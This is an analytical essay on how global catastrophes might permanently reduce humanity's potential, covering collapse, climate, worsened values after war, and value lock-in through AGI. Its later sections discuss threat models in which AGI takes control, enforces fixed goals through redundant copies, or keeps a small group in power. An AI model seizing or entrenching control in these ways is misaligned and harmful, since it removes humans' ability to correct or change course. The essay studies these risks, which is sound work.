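Tainter thinks the modern world differs from the ancient one partly because it is "full", with complex societies occupying almost all of it. If one government fell apart, a neighbour would absorb the territory or other countries would pay to keep the state going. He therefore thinks a single nation can no longer collapse on its own. But a nuclear winter could weaken every possible rescuer at the same time, a situation his ancient cases don't cover.

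Ordinary people were also better prepared for collapse in the past. Childe thinks most residents of the first cities were still peasants, who could feed themselves if the temple or palace stopped functioning. Most people in today's cities have neither land nor farming skills. Tainter thinks the collapse of a highly industrialized society would almost certainly cause an overwhelming loss of life.

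More cases would help only a little with these problems. In 2025 Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, published *Goliath's Curse*, a long history of societal collapse. Peter Turchin, who also writes about why societies break down, praises it on Penguin Random House's *Luke Kemp* page for analysing dozens of cases from the Palaeolithic to today, but none of them was a worldwide loss of cities. (He isn't the Turchin who worked with Denkenberger on the colour scale.) According to BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of Goliath's Curse by Luke Kemp*, Kemp traces collapse back to a change that began 12,000 years ago, when egalitarian hunter-gatherers started to settle down and form hierarchies dominated by a few people. In a review quoted by NetGalley, Ed Simon says the book offers "a novel theory of civilizational development". The publisher chose Turchin's and Simon's comments to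 sell the book, so they are weak evidence that its theory is right.

His emphasis on domination does matter when judging what a collapse destroys. Childe, who admired the achievements of early cities, also thought their small ruling class took most of the surplus and left the majority with barely enough to live on. Egyptian peasants went on using stone and wooden tools long after their rulers had metal. If a collapse mainly frees people from such rulers, a historian who measures the harm by lost palaces will exaggerate it. This is a reason to value early cities less, but it isn't evidence about whether people would build them again.

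### Farming in an unstable climate

Civilization might not recover because of shortages of fuel and minerals or the loss of industrial knowledge. Denkenberger and colleagues add that the future climate might be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years.

Every known origin of cities falls within that period, although our species is much older. Tainter cites an estimate that people lived in small, independent communities for 99.8% of human history. Perhaps cities require a stable climate, in which case they could return only while the climate remained suitable. Or perhaps people first needed thousands of years to develop crops and farming methods. Survivors of a modern collapse would already have these, so cities could return fairly quickly.

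Cities are sensitive to the climate because they depend on surplus food. Suppose a village's good harvests produce 120% of what it needs and its bad harvests produce 50%. With one bad harvest every ten years, the village could feed itself and about 13 townspeople for every 100 villagers, if none of the stored food spoiled. With one bad harvest every three years, it couldn't even feed itself, although its good harvests would be as large as before.

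A nuclear winter would probably end too soon to prevent cities from returning, and Denkenberger and colleagues think that even a huge volcanic eruption would be unlikely to cause a thousand years of cooling. Extreme greenhouse warming could last much longer. The danger also grows if survivors take tens of thousands of years to recover for some other reason, because the present stable climate could end first.

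Survivors could adapt by planting several crops, keeping animals, fishing, storing more grain, and moving to river valleys where irrigation made harvests less dependent on local rain. Cities would need only a few reliable farming regions to begin again. For the climate alone to prevent their return forever, it would have to stay too unreliable in every potential farming region for as long as people survived.

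## Whether a catastrophe makes human values worse, and for how long

A catastrophe could reduce humanity's potential by making people's values worse, even if cities and industry survived. This is the fourth route on ALLFED's list. Denkenberger and colleagues describe it only briefly, saying that the trauma of one catastrophe makes other catastrophes, including global totalitarianism, more likely.

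Hunger and violence after a catastrophe might teach people that strangers are dangerous. Frightened people might then accept strict rules and strong leaders, who would face little opposition if they wanted to rearm or attack a neighbour. This would make another war or a lasting dictatorship more likely.

Any of these steps could fail. People might come to fear strangers without wanting a strong leader, or they might want to fight but lack the means. Denkenberger and colleagues raise the second possibility when they consider how one nuclear war would affect the chance of another. The first war might raise the risk, but it might also use up or destroy most of the warheads, or leave civilization too damaged to launch more. People with much worse values could then be less dangerous than we are, at least for a while.

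### Further catastrophes or a poorer future

Worse values could also do harm without causing another catastrophe. For example, people might live in peace for a million years while keeping slaves. The survey's fourth route doesn't cover this, because it mentions only values that make further global catastrophes more likely. A respondent who worried about a peaceful but cruel future would have had to count it under "etc.", or under the fifth route if AI preserved the cruelty.

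The two harms depend very differently on how long the change lasts. As an invented example, suppose that worse values at first add 0.01% a year to the risk of an existential catastrophe that destroys everything of value. They also make life 10% less valuable at first. Both effects then fade at the same steady rate, halving every *h* years. The added risk sums to about 1.44 × *h* × 0.01%, and the poorer lives cost as much as 1.44 × *h* years at the full 10%. For a future of a million years, the losses are:

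| Time for the change to halve | Loss through further catastrophes | Loss through poorer lives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 250 years | 3.5% | 0.004% |
| 2,500 years | 30% | 0.04% |
| It never fades | 99% | 10% |

A temporary worsening of values does nearly all of its long-run damage by causing further catastrophes. The worse lives people lead under those values become a large loss only if the change is close to permanent.

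### Whether civilization would return to its old course

*The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Beckstead, 2015) argues that a global catastrophe could worsen humanity's long-term prospects even if it didn't cause extinction. The post appeared on GiveWell's blog and explained the thinking of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Some people concerned with the far future disagree with Beckstead and think that humanity would eventually recover from anything short of extinction, with its prospects much as before.

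Beckstead compares "level 1" events, which kill hundreds of millions of people, with "level 2" events, which kill everyone. He thinks every danger he knows of, with the possible exception of AI, is much more likely to cause a level 1 event than a level 2 event. Even a small chance of never fully recovering from a level 1 event could therefore make the two equally important. To use invented numbers, if a level 1 event had a 20% chance of happening this century, a level 2 event had a 0.2% chance, and one in a hundred level 1 events ruined humanity's prospects for good, then both kinds would be equally likely to ruin those prospects. Beckstead gives no figure for the chance of never fully recovering, which he calls highly uncertain, but he guesses that full recovery is significantly more likely than not.

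He doubts recovery mainly because the past few centuries have been so unusual. They brought democracy, religious tolerance, the abolition of slavery, greater equality for women and, he thinks, the lowest rates of violence in history. Nobody knows quite why these changes happened. When Beckstead asked historians whether technological progress had been inevitable, they disagreed with one another. David Christian thought people were bound to industrialize in some form, and pointed out that four regions with little contact had developed along similar lines. Joel Mokyr thought industry had depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, whose members experimented and questioned authority. If Mokyr is right, a change in values could also prevent survivors from rebuilding industry.

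The evidence from past disasters is inconclusive. The Black Death killed somewhere between 17% and 45% of the world's people, but this was before the rapid progress began. The two world wars and the 1918 flu each killed about 5% or less. Beckstead compares us to someone looking after a sapling who knows little about trees. If 40% of its branches were cut off, that person could hardly be confident that it would still grow as tall.

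He also describes how the world's values could become worse on average even if no individual survivor's values did. If a catastrophe killed mostly people in open societies, authoritarian countries would hold more of the world's power, and their culture might spread and become permanent. Wars between states might also become common again. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, and Beckstead warns that a similar programme with later technology could be far more destructive.

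If nobody knows what keeps progress going, however, then for all we know a shock could speed it up as well as stop it. Beckstead notes that conditions today are favourable by historical standards, which is some reason to expect a random change to be for the worse. This supports a higher chance of harm, but it doesn't justify any particular percentage.

### Threats and strict social norms

Part of the proposed mechanism can be checked against evidence. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand 2011) reports a survey of 6,823 people in 33 nations, conducted between 2000 and 2003. Respondents rated statements about their own country, such as that it had many social norms and that people strongly disapproved of inappropriate behaviour. The paper calls nations "tight" if they have strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them, and "loose" if they have weak norms and high tolerance.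 Tightness scores ranged from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan.

Tight nations tended to have faced more threats and to have less freedom. The table gives correlations with tightness, adjusted for national wealth. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Feature of the nation | Correlation with tightness |
|---|---|
| Food deprivation | 0.52 |
| Floods, cyclones, droughts and similar disasters | 0.47 |
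| Territorial threats from neighbours, 1918–2001 | 0.41 |
| Historical prevalence of disease | 0.36 |
| Autocratic government | 0.47 |
| Civil liberties | −0.45 |
| Taking part in petitions, demonstrations and similar actions | −0.40 |

This pattern fits the idea that people who face danger want order. But a correlation of 0.47 leaves more than three quarters of the variation unexplained, and some nations don't fit the pattern. Ukraine was the loosest nation in the sample, although famine and war killed millions there in the 20th century. Norway, which is rich and safe, was tighter than Japan.

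The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Gelfand expects that it often runs both ways. An autocrat could impose strict norms on people who never asked for them, and the survey didn't measure whether people in tight nations wanted authoritarian leaders. These figures also don't establish that disasters are correlated with autocracy. If disasters and autocracy each correlate at 0.47 with tightness, their correlation with each other could mathematically be anything from −0.56 to 1.

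Most of the threats in the survey were chronic or repeated over decades, so the results are weak evidence about a single enormous shock such as a global collapse. How survivors fed themselves might matter as much as what they had been through. Earlier studies of traditional societies, which Gelfand cites, found that farmers brought up their children more strictly than people who lived by hunting and fishing, perhaps because growing crops takes more coordination. Survivors who lost industry and went back to farming by hand might become stricter for that reason alone.

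Which people survived would matter too. If a nuclear winter did most of its harm in the Northern Hemisphere, survivors might come disproportionately from places such as Australia, Brazil and New Zealand. These were the only three Southern Hemisphere nations in the sample, and all scored between 3.5 and 4.4, well below the average of 6.5. Three nations are too few for a prediction, but they illustrate how a catastrophe could leave the world's norms looser on average even if the shock made every survivor somewhat stricter.

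### Trust and loyalty after war

Studies of war give better evidence about cause and effect, because they can compare people who suffered more violence with people who suffered less. Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, killed more than 50,000 civilians and displaced nearly half of the population. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) describes a survey of over 10,000 households there three to five years after the war ended. The war had killed someone in 44% of these households. Compared with people from other households, those whose households had directly experienced violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote. They were also more likely to help maintain local roads.

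Bauer and colleagues combined 16 papers on the effects of wartime violence and found that people exposed to it tended to join more groups and behave more generously. Some of the evidence came from experiments in which participants could share real rewards with an anonymous stranger. This seems to contradict the idea that trauma destroys cooperation. But Bauer and colleagues suspected that the extra generosity was mostly towards people's own village or group, which could also make it easier to start another war. Too few studies had distinguished insiders from outsiders for them to be sure.

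A much larger analysis, *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence* (Barceló, 2025), has since supported the suspicion. It reanalysed the original data from 172 studies in more than 50 countries. People exposed to violence were more hostile to their former enemies and more loyal to their own side. Both results held up in the strongest studies, those designed most like experiments. Exposed people also joined more social groups, although publication bias may have exaggerated that effect. Barceló found no consistent increase in altruism, voting or trust in people generally, so the hopeful conclusion of 2016 now looks too broad.

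The evidence for the next step in the mechanism, support for authoritarian rule, is weak. Barceló found no consistent effect on authoritarian or anti-democratic attitudes. Mistrust of institutions rose slightly across all the studies, but the effect disappeared in those with the strongest designs, perhaps because there were too few to detect it.

Studies that compare more and less exposed people miss any change that affects everyone, so their results are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose a war raised support for a dictator from 20% to 50% in bombed and unbombed towns alike. A study comparing the towns would find no effect. After a nuclear war, the shock would have reached almost everyone, and the shared changes might be the largest.

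These results may not apply to a global collapse for other reasons too. Sierra Leone lost roughly 1% of its people to violence, whereas the estimate for a nuclear war is that 90% of the initial survivors would starve. Sierra Leone also recovered with the help of British and United Nations troops and a great deal of foreign investment, which might not be available if every country were in trouble. The most consistent effect, hostility to a wartime enemy, seems more relevant to a war between India and Pakistan than to a volcanic eruption, even if both cut world harvests by 10%.

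### How long the changes last

War's effects on attitudes don't seem to fade quickly. The studies Bauer and colleagues collected took place between five months and 65 years after the violence, and the effects did not shrink with time. Barceló also found that the time since a conflict made little difference to people's hostility or group loyalty.

Some effects reach later generations, but they don't always make people more hostile. Barceló cites studies in Greece and the United States in which descendants of displaced people were more supportive of refugees, so a family's memory of suffering can apparently lead to sympathy for strangers.

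Gelfand's data weakly suggest that tightness may persist much longer. A nation's tightness correlated at 0.77 with its population density in 1500, but at only 0.31 with its density in 2000. Perhaps strict norms that crowded societies developed long ago have outlasted the conditions that produced them. However, judging by its reported significance, the first correlation seems to cover only about a dozen nations, and countries that were crowded in 1500 may share other features that still affect their tightness.

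The two German samples are evidence for the opposite view. About a decade after reunification, people in the former East Germany scored 7.5 for tightness and people in the former West scored 6.5. Four decades under very different governments had left a gap of only one point, while the highest and lowest national scores were more than ten points apart. Each sample came from only one or two places, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

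We can't infer much from this evidence about whether values would stay worse for thousands of years. A change that halved every 250 years would still have about 84% of its strength after 65 years, and a decline that small could easily be missed in a survey. After 2,500 years, only 0.1% would be left. The evidence is therefore as consistent with a change that eventually disappears as with a permanent one. People also have children, migrate, meet outsiders and argue with their parents, which gives later generations chances to drop the values they inherited. Without some technology such as AI to preserve them, worse values would probably do lasting damage only by causing another catastrophe.

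### Worse by whose standard

The fourth route partly avoids the need for a moral standard, because in principle someone could estimate whether values raise the risk of catastrophe without judging whether those values are good. Strict norms might even reduce the risk, since Gelfand argues that they help people coordinate against disease and natural disasters. Judging whether a peaceful future would be poorer does require a moral standard, as does the fifth route.

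One option is for respondents to use their own values. Beckstead does this openly, describing democracy and tolerance as progress in terms of "utilitarian-type values", so readers who disagree can adjust his conclusion. ALLFED's respondents had no space to explain their standard, and people tend to prefer what they grew up with. Gelfand observes that members of tight and loose cultures may each see the other's way of life as unjust and immoral, and quotes Herodotus, who thought every people would choose its own customs as the best. Researchers from loose countries could therefore rate a move towards strictness as a loss when researchers from tight countries would rate it as a gain.

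Another option is to count values as worse the further they move from what people would endorse if they were better informed and had time to think. Unlike using a respondent's own values as the standard, this allows for the possibility that our present values are mistaken. But nobody can survey what people would endorse under those conditions. People who lived through a famine might also reach different conclusions from those who never had, however long both groups thought about it, so someone would have to decide whose conclusions counted.

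Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring things such as trust, crime and support for democracy, but their conclusions can depend on what they choose to measure. In Gelfand's data, tight nations had fewer murders and burglaries but also fewer civil liberties, so a move towards tightness would look like an improvement to researchers who measured only crime.

Stronger group loyalty, the clearest effect of war in Barceló's analysis, is a good test of all three standards. After a war, for example, the people of a town might share food with one another but refuse to trade with the former enemy across the river.

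| Standard | Judgement of the town's new loyalty |
|---|---|
| Own values, for someone who counts everyone equally | Worse, if outsiders lose more than neighbours gain |
| Own values, for someone who prizes solidarity | Probably better |
| Values endorsed on reflection | Mixed, if people would still approve of the sharing but not of blaming everyone across the river |
| Membership of local groups | Better |
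| Trust in people generally | Possibly no change |
| Difference in trust between insiders and outsiders | Worse |

The result for general trust could reflect a rise in trust within groups and a fall in trust between them. Suppose the townspeople used to trust 60% of their neighbours and 30% of the people across the river, and now trust 80% and 10%. If the two groups are the same size, the townspeople still trust 45% of people overall. Surveys often ask whether "most people can be trusted", and the answers could stay the same while the town became much more willing to fight.

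For ALLFED's purpose, the gap between people's trust in insiders and their trust in outsiders is probably the most useful of these measures, especially between countries with nuclear weapons. It doesn't require agreement about what makes a good life, and it is plausibly connected to war. Its connection to the value of a peaceful far future is much weaker, but no other proxy is obviously better for measuring that.

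### When catastrophes lead to reform

The strongest historical case against expecting worse values is what happened after the Second World War, which killed 2% to 4% of the world's people. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945 and adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. In 1951, France and West Germany, which had fought each other in three major wars since 1870, agreed with four other countries to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The founders of these institutions wanted to prevent another such war, and the memory of the last one helped them persuade others.

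This is consistent with the evidence that war makes people hostile to their enemies. Many French people could have kept resenting Germans while their government made another war harder to start. Institutions can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if attitudes have worsened, so a measure based only on attitudes could miss the improvement.

But one success is weak evidence of a pattern. Governments also founded the League of Nations after the First World War, and it failed to prevent the Second. The Second World War also led to nuclear weapons, which the catastrophe in ALLFED's first question requires. And, as Beckstead points out, the war might have ended less favourably.

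Beckstead considers the more general argument that a catastrophe could serve as a warning, but replies that people tend to learn narrow lessons. The 1918 flu still helps people argue for pandemic preparation, but it did little to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. He also thinks that hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely large loss in exchange for better preparation against the same kind of event.

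A respondent could still allow for reform by subtracting the risk it would be expected to remove. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a catastrophe worsens values enough to add 2 percentage points to later existential risk, and a 30% chance that it leads to reforms that remove 1 point. The expected increase is 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 if reform is ignored.

The chance of reform probably depends on the size of the catastrophe. The reforms after 1945 needed functioning governments, and the United States, which paid for much of Europe's recovery, had suffered little damage at home. A regional war that cut world harvests by 10% might leave similarly undamaged countries able to organize a response. A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia would destroy much of the capacity for reform.

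## Whether worse values would become permanent through AI

Worse values that would otherwise fade within a few generations could become permanent if people built AGI first. This is ALLFED's fifth route, and it has three steps. First, a catastrophe changes who builds AGI or what those people want. Their values then enter the system through the instructions they write for it or the behaviour they reward and discourage in training. Finally, the AGI or whoever controls it prevents later generations from changing course.

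Any of these three steps could fail to happen. A famine might embitter millions of people but not the few who build AGI. The builders might be bitter too, but keep using instructions that their predecessors wrote in better times. Or the AGI might take on the builders' outlook but let people vote to change it later. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all three would have a one-in-eight chance of happening after a catastrophe.

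Disaster relief might also have a lasting benefit through its effect on AI. In a forum comment, Denkenberger suggested that saving lives in a catastrophe would reduce the trauma, "perhaps resulting in better values ending up in AGI".

### What "worse values in AGI" could mean

The survey's wording covers at least three outcomes, and they call for different kinds of prevention.

An AGI might do exactly what a crueler society wants. Suppose the winners of a nuclear war come to believe that people in the defeated country deserve nothing. They build an AGI that works perfectly and tell it to run the world on that basis. Research on making AI follow its makers' wishes would only make the AGI better at carrying out this plan.

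Or an AGI might have goals that nobody chose, because the catastrophe disrupted safety work. The catastrophe might have killed experienced researchers, or frightened governments into skipping tests so that a rival wouldn't get ahead. The developers could have the same values as developers today and still lose control of what they built. Safety research would help most in this case. Strictly speaking, nobody would have "placed" these values into the AGI, but a respondent could easily have included this outcome.

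A small group might also use AI to keep power. After a catastrophe, people might accept emergency rule, and fewer rivals might be left to oppose it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse orders, but AI could do those jobs. Most people's values could then make no difference to how society is run, even if those values had not become worse. MacAskill's *Better Futures* essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and more likely to produce extremely bad outcomes, such as torturing their enemies for entertainment. Safety research would do little to stop a small group from keeping power this way, but limits on who may control powerful AI might help.

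### How AI could prevent change

The argument that AI makes permanent lock-in possible comes mainly from "AGI and Lock-in", a 2022 report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. MacAskill summarizes it with an example. One country, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI, and wants to preserve a constitution forever. It could proceed as follows:

1. Build an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
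2. Give this AGI the power to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check whether newer AGIs have drifted from its goals as they learned.

Human institutions have never been able to take the last step. MacAskill compares it to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what they meant.

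MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove most of the causes of change in history. One cause is that rulers die, but digital minds need not die. If Stalin could have made a digital copy of himself in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with more copies. Another cause is that children disagree with their parents. People might be able to choose the preferences of the AIs that come after them, and perhaps those of their biological children too. A dictator who could do this would hardly need surveillance, because the population would sincerely approve of the regime. A third cause is that adults change their minds. A zealot might be able to prevent this by editing his own brain so that no evidence could weaken his faith.

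Inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals have also brought down governments. A civilization that had already discovered nearly everything would face few surprises from new technology, and it could predict and manage most natural disasters. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Without one, two powers could still sign a treaty enforced by AGI if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to trust them. In space, if a star system were much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claimed it first might keep it indefinitely.

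Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, the decisive event could be a war that determined which country built AGI first, even if a government kept changing for a million years afterwards. A catastrophe could therefore have permanent effects through AI even if no AGI ever enforced a fixed constitution.

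### Doubts about permanence

MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, whose ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but not that this one will. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supports it.

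Checking new AGIs against the original also leaves some room for change. The original would have to apply what its makers wanted in, say, 2040 to beings and situations they never imagined. Exact copies would give the same ruling on a new question, but the makers might not have agreed with it. Over a million years, many such rulings might lead far from the constitution's original purpose.

Making values permanent through AI also depends on people being able to give an AGI the goals they intend and keep those goals from changing. If that proves too difficult, a cruel society couldn't use AGI to make its cruelty permanent. But this is little comfort, because an AGI with some other goal could still take control and protect that goal.

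Even if lock-in is possible, it would happen only if someone wanted it. MacAskill thinks many people would, because rulers have so often tried to entrench their beliefs. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 their religion had disappeared from Europe. Another of his examples shows how easily such efforts can fail. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Mary's effort failed because she died and her successor disagreed with her, and AI might remove both of those obstacles.

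MacAskill considers it "reasonably likely" that events in our lifetimes will have extremely persistent effects. He expects the variance in how valuable the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. These are his own judgements, not model results. The technical argument that AGI could make values permanent seems convincing if AGI can keep its goals reliably. It is much harder to predict how many people would use AGI for this purpose and whether others could stop them.

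### Whether bad values would fade before AGI arrived

A catastrophe severe enough to ruin people's values might also destroy the industry needed to build AGI. AGI would then arrive much later, and Denkenberger and colleagues write in their 2021 paper on the loss of industry that the bad values "could have decayed out by then".

How much would be left depends on how quickly the change in values faded. As an invented example, suppose it halved every 25 years. After 10 years, 76% of it would remain, but after 200 years only 0.4% would. If AGI then preserved whatever was left, the loss by this route would be roughly

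*L* = *q* × *s* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *s* is the share of the future's value that would be lost if AGI locked in the values at their worst, *q* is the chance that AGI locks in values at all, *t* is the time from the catastrophe to AGI, and *h* is the time the change takes to halve.

A milder catastrophe could therefore do more harm than a severe one. Suppose that *q* is 50% and the half-life is 25 years. A regional war leaves industry intact but worsens values enough that 4% of the future would be lost if AGI preserved them immediately. AGI arrives 10 years later, so the loss is about 1.5%. A global war makes values five times worse by the same measure, but it also destroys industry, so AGI takes 200 years and the loss is about 0.04%. An extra delay of 58 years would be enough to offset the fivefold difference in values.

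The comparison covers only harm through AI. The global war would do far more damage in other ways, and a 10% chance of permanently losing industry would by itself reduce the future's expected value by 9.9% on the figures used earlier. But the comparison means that the fifth route matters most for the smaller disasters in ALLFED's survey, such as those that cut food production by 10%.

It also complicates the case for saving industry. If preparation kept factories running through the global war, and AGI still arrived 10 years later, the loss through AI would rise from 0.04% to 7.6%, unless the preparation also spared people some of the trauma. In these examples, saving industry would still be worthwhile, but by much less than if we considered only the 9.9%.

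An evaluation on Sciety, a website that collects reviews of research, criticizes ALLFED's work on food because comparing resilient foods only with AGI safety could hide it if both did net harm. For example, resilient foods, unlike AGI safety work, could do harm by keeping AGI on schedule while people were still traumatized, though feeding people would presumably also make them less traumatized.

### How AGI forecasts change the answer

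Forecasts made in 2026 of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ by almost two decades. In July, the forecast on the prediction website Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that its median expert expected AGI in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The institute's demanding standard requires AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

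Suppose a catastrophe happens at the start of 2027 and doesn't affect any of these dates. The table shows how much of the change in values would remain when AGI arrived. The last row adds a 200-year delay to the experts' date.

| AGI arrives | Change halves every 5 years | Every 25 years | Every 250 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2032 | 45% | 85% | 98% |
| 2047 | 6% | 57% | 95% |
| 2050 | 4% | 53% | 94% |
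| 2250 | Almost none | 0.2% | 54% |

If the change fades quickly, how much of it remains depends heavily on which forecast is right. With a five-year half-life, about eleven times as much would remain in October 2032 as in 2050. If it fades over centuries, almost all of it would remain under any of the three forecasts, and even a 200-year delay would leave more than half. Studies of war haven't found that its effects on attitudes shrink over several decades, so the five-year column seems the least realistic for those effects.

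If a catastrophe has already made values worse, early AGI is more likely to make that change permanent because values have had less time to recover. But early AGI also leaves less time for a catastrophe to happen first. Suppose such catastrophes have a 1% chance of happening each year, and the change in values they cause has a 25-year half-life. If AGI arrives in about six years, the expected change remaining at that point is 5.5% of the initial change from a single catastrophe. If it arrives in 23 years, the figure is 17%, because there is more time for catastrophes to happen. A respondent estimating the loss from a given war should therefore worry more about early AGI, while a funder deciding how much to spend on preventing wars might worry more about late AGI.

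### Why the values might not simply fade

A steady half-life assumes that nobody works to preserve the new values. MacAskill describes how a government could reach "lock-in escape velocity", turning short-term power into permanent power. Leaders who expect to hold power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on.

Whether leaders could keep power indefinitely depends on how their risk of losing it changes over time. If they had a 10% chance of losing power at every stage, they would have only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, though these would last more than 10,000 years. If the risk halved at each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing power. So leaders could start without AGI, as long as they lasted until they had it and their hold on power kept getting stronger.

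Written institutions can also preserve values for a long time without a dictator. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have done this with their constitution, whose liberal values have lasted in recognizable form for over 250 years. If the United States built AGI first and based the new order on those values, the founders would have influenced the very long run. Emergency laws passed after a catastrophe could last in the same way, even after the fear that prompted them faded.

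Another problem with waiting for bad values to fade is that the survivors wouldn't necessarily return to ours. After 200 years without industry, the people who built AGI might have forgotten the war but have values that developed in a poor farming society, which might be better or worse than today's. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that modern liberal values were partly an accident. If China had industrialized first, they suggest, today's values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. If this is right, a long delay would replace the survivors' bad values with unpredictable ones, a change the formula above leaves out.

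### How much is lost if AI has only some of our values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future would be almost worthless unless it reliably inherited human morality in detail. For example, a mind might share almost every human value but never get bored. It could then find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery and love but not care whether it had really discovered anything or loved anyone. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

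In these examples, value works more like a product than a sum. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. Losing one ingredient completely removes 10% of the value if we average the scores, but all of it if we multiply them. If every ingredient instead scores 0.9, the loss is 10% with averaging and 65% with multiplying. If value works like a product, a catastrophe that made an AGI's values slightly worse in many ways could be nearly as bad as one that made them terrible in a single way.

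Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument in *Losing the Future*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the main reason to expect minds in the distant future to have any particular feature is that something wants them to have it. An AI that didn't value consciousness would have no reason to create conscious beings, and might remove its own consciousness if it wasn't useful. They guess that a superintelligent AI would have significantly less than a 50% chance of caring about consciousness, and an even lower chance of caring about happy experiences. Even if it did care about happiness, it might fill galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure. They consider this an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with a future of varied lives among people who care about one another.

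This is a good argument for expecting a near-total loss if disrupted safety work led to an AGI with goals nobody chose. It applies less well to an AGI that faithfully followed the values of its builders, if they had lived through a catastrophe. They might care less about strangers, but they would still get bored, fall in love and want their children to be conscious, so their values would not be missing a whole ingredient of a good life. But Yudkowsky also thinks a good future must inherit the standards people use to improve their morality. If AGI made a frightened society's values permanent before anyone could reconsider them, the loss might be much larger than those values alone would suggest.

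### Whether moral agreement or compromise could reduce the loss

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would eventually agree on better values, even with help from AI advisers who could reason about ethics better than any human. Much of today's agreement is about things useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everyone has plenty of both, people who want maximum pleasure and people who want their preferences satisfied could aim for very different worlds. Social pressure can also produce agreement without reflection. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many people might also never ask an AI adviser to question their basic values, just as politicians rarely appoint advisers who reject their whole worldview.

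They are more hopeful about compromise. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives an example in which one side wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals and the other wants to preserve nature. If they fought for control, each side would have an expected value of 50. If they agreed to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those that the nature lovers cared about least, each side could be sure of about 60.

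After a catastrophe, compromise might save much of the future's value even if most people had become less caring. In another invented example, people who care about everyone hold half of the world's resources before a war but only a fifth afterwards. If value rises in proportion to the resources they control, and they can't trade with the majority, the war destroys 60% of the value by their standards. If they can trade, and the majority is indifferent to the welfare of digital minds rather than hostile to it, the minority could pay for better treatment cheaply, and the loss might be only a few percent.

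Several things could prevent such deals. A dictator would have nobody to bargain with. A majority could ban what the minority valued most. If both sides wanted every galaxy for incompatible purposes, there would be little to trade. Threats are another danger. A group that didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless animal lovers handed over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that, on many moral views, carrying out even a small number of threats could destroy most of the future's value. War tends to make people more hostile to their former enemies, so the catastrophes most likely to worsen values might also make deals rarer and threats more common.

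In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. As he worked through these arguments, he moved closer to 10% and then settled on 5% to 10%. He therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that most possible futures miss most of the value, but not that a future is almost worthless unless it inherits human values precisely.

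With an estimate this low, the measured size of a loss depends heavily on the baseline. A fall from 8% to 6% of the best possible value is a loss of a quarter of the future's expected value, but only 2% of the best possible value.

If an AGI faithfully served a harsher society, a moderate loss of humanity's potential seems more plausible than a near-total one, as long as people with other values kept some power and could bargain with the majority. If they lost that power, the loss could be close to total. The size of the loss therefore depends in large part on whether the catastrophe also led to a dictatorship.

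### Overlap with AI risk that exists anyway

AGI might go wrong even without a prior catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues call it "a major, independent risk" and model it separately from the loss of industry. But a respondent thinking about worse values in AGI could easily include some of this independent risk.

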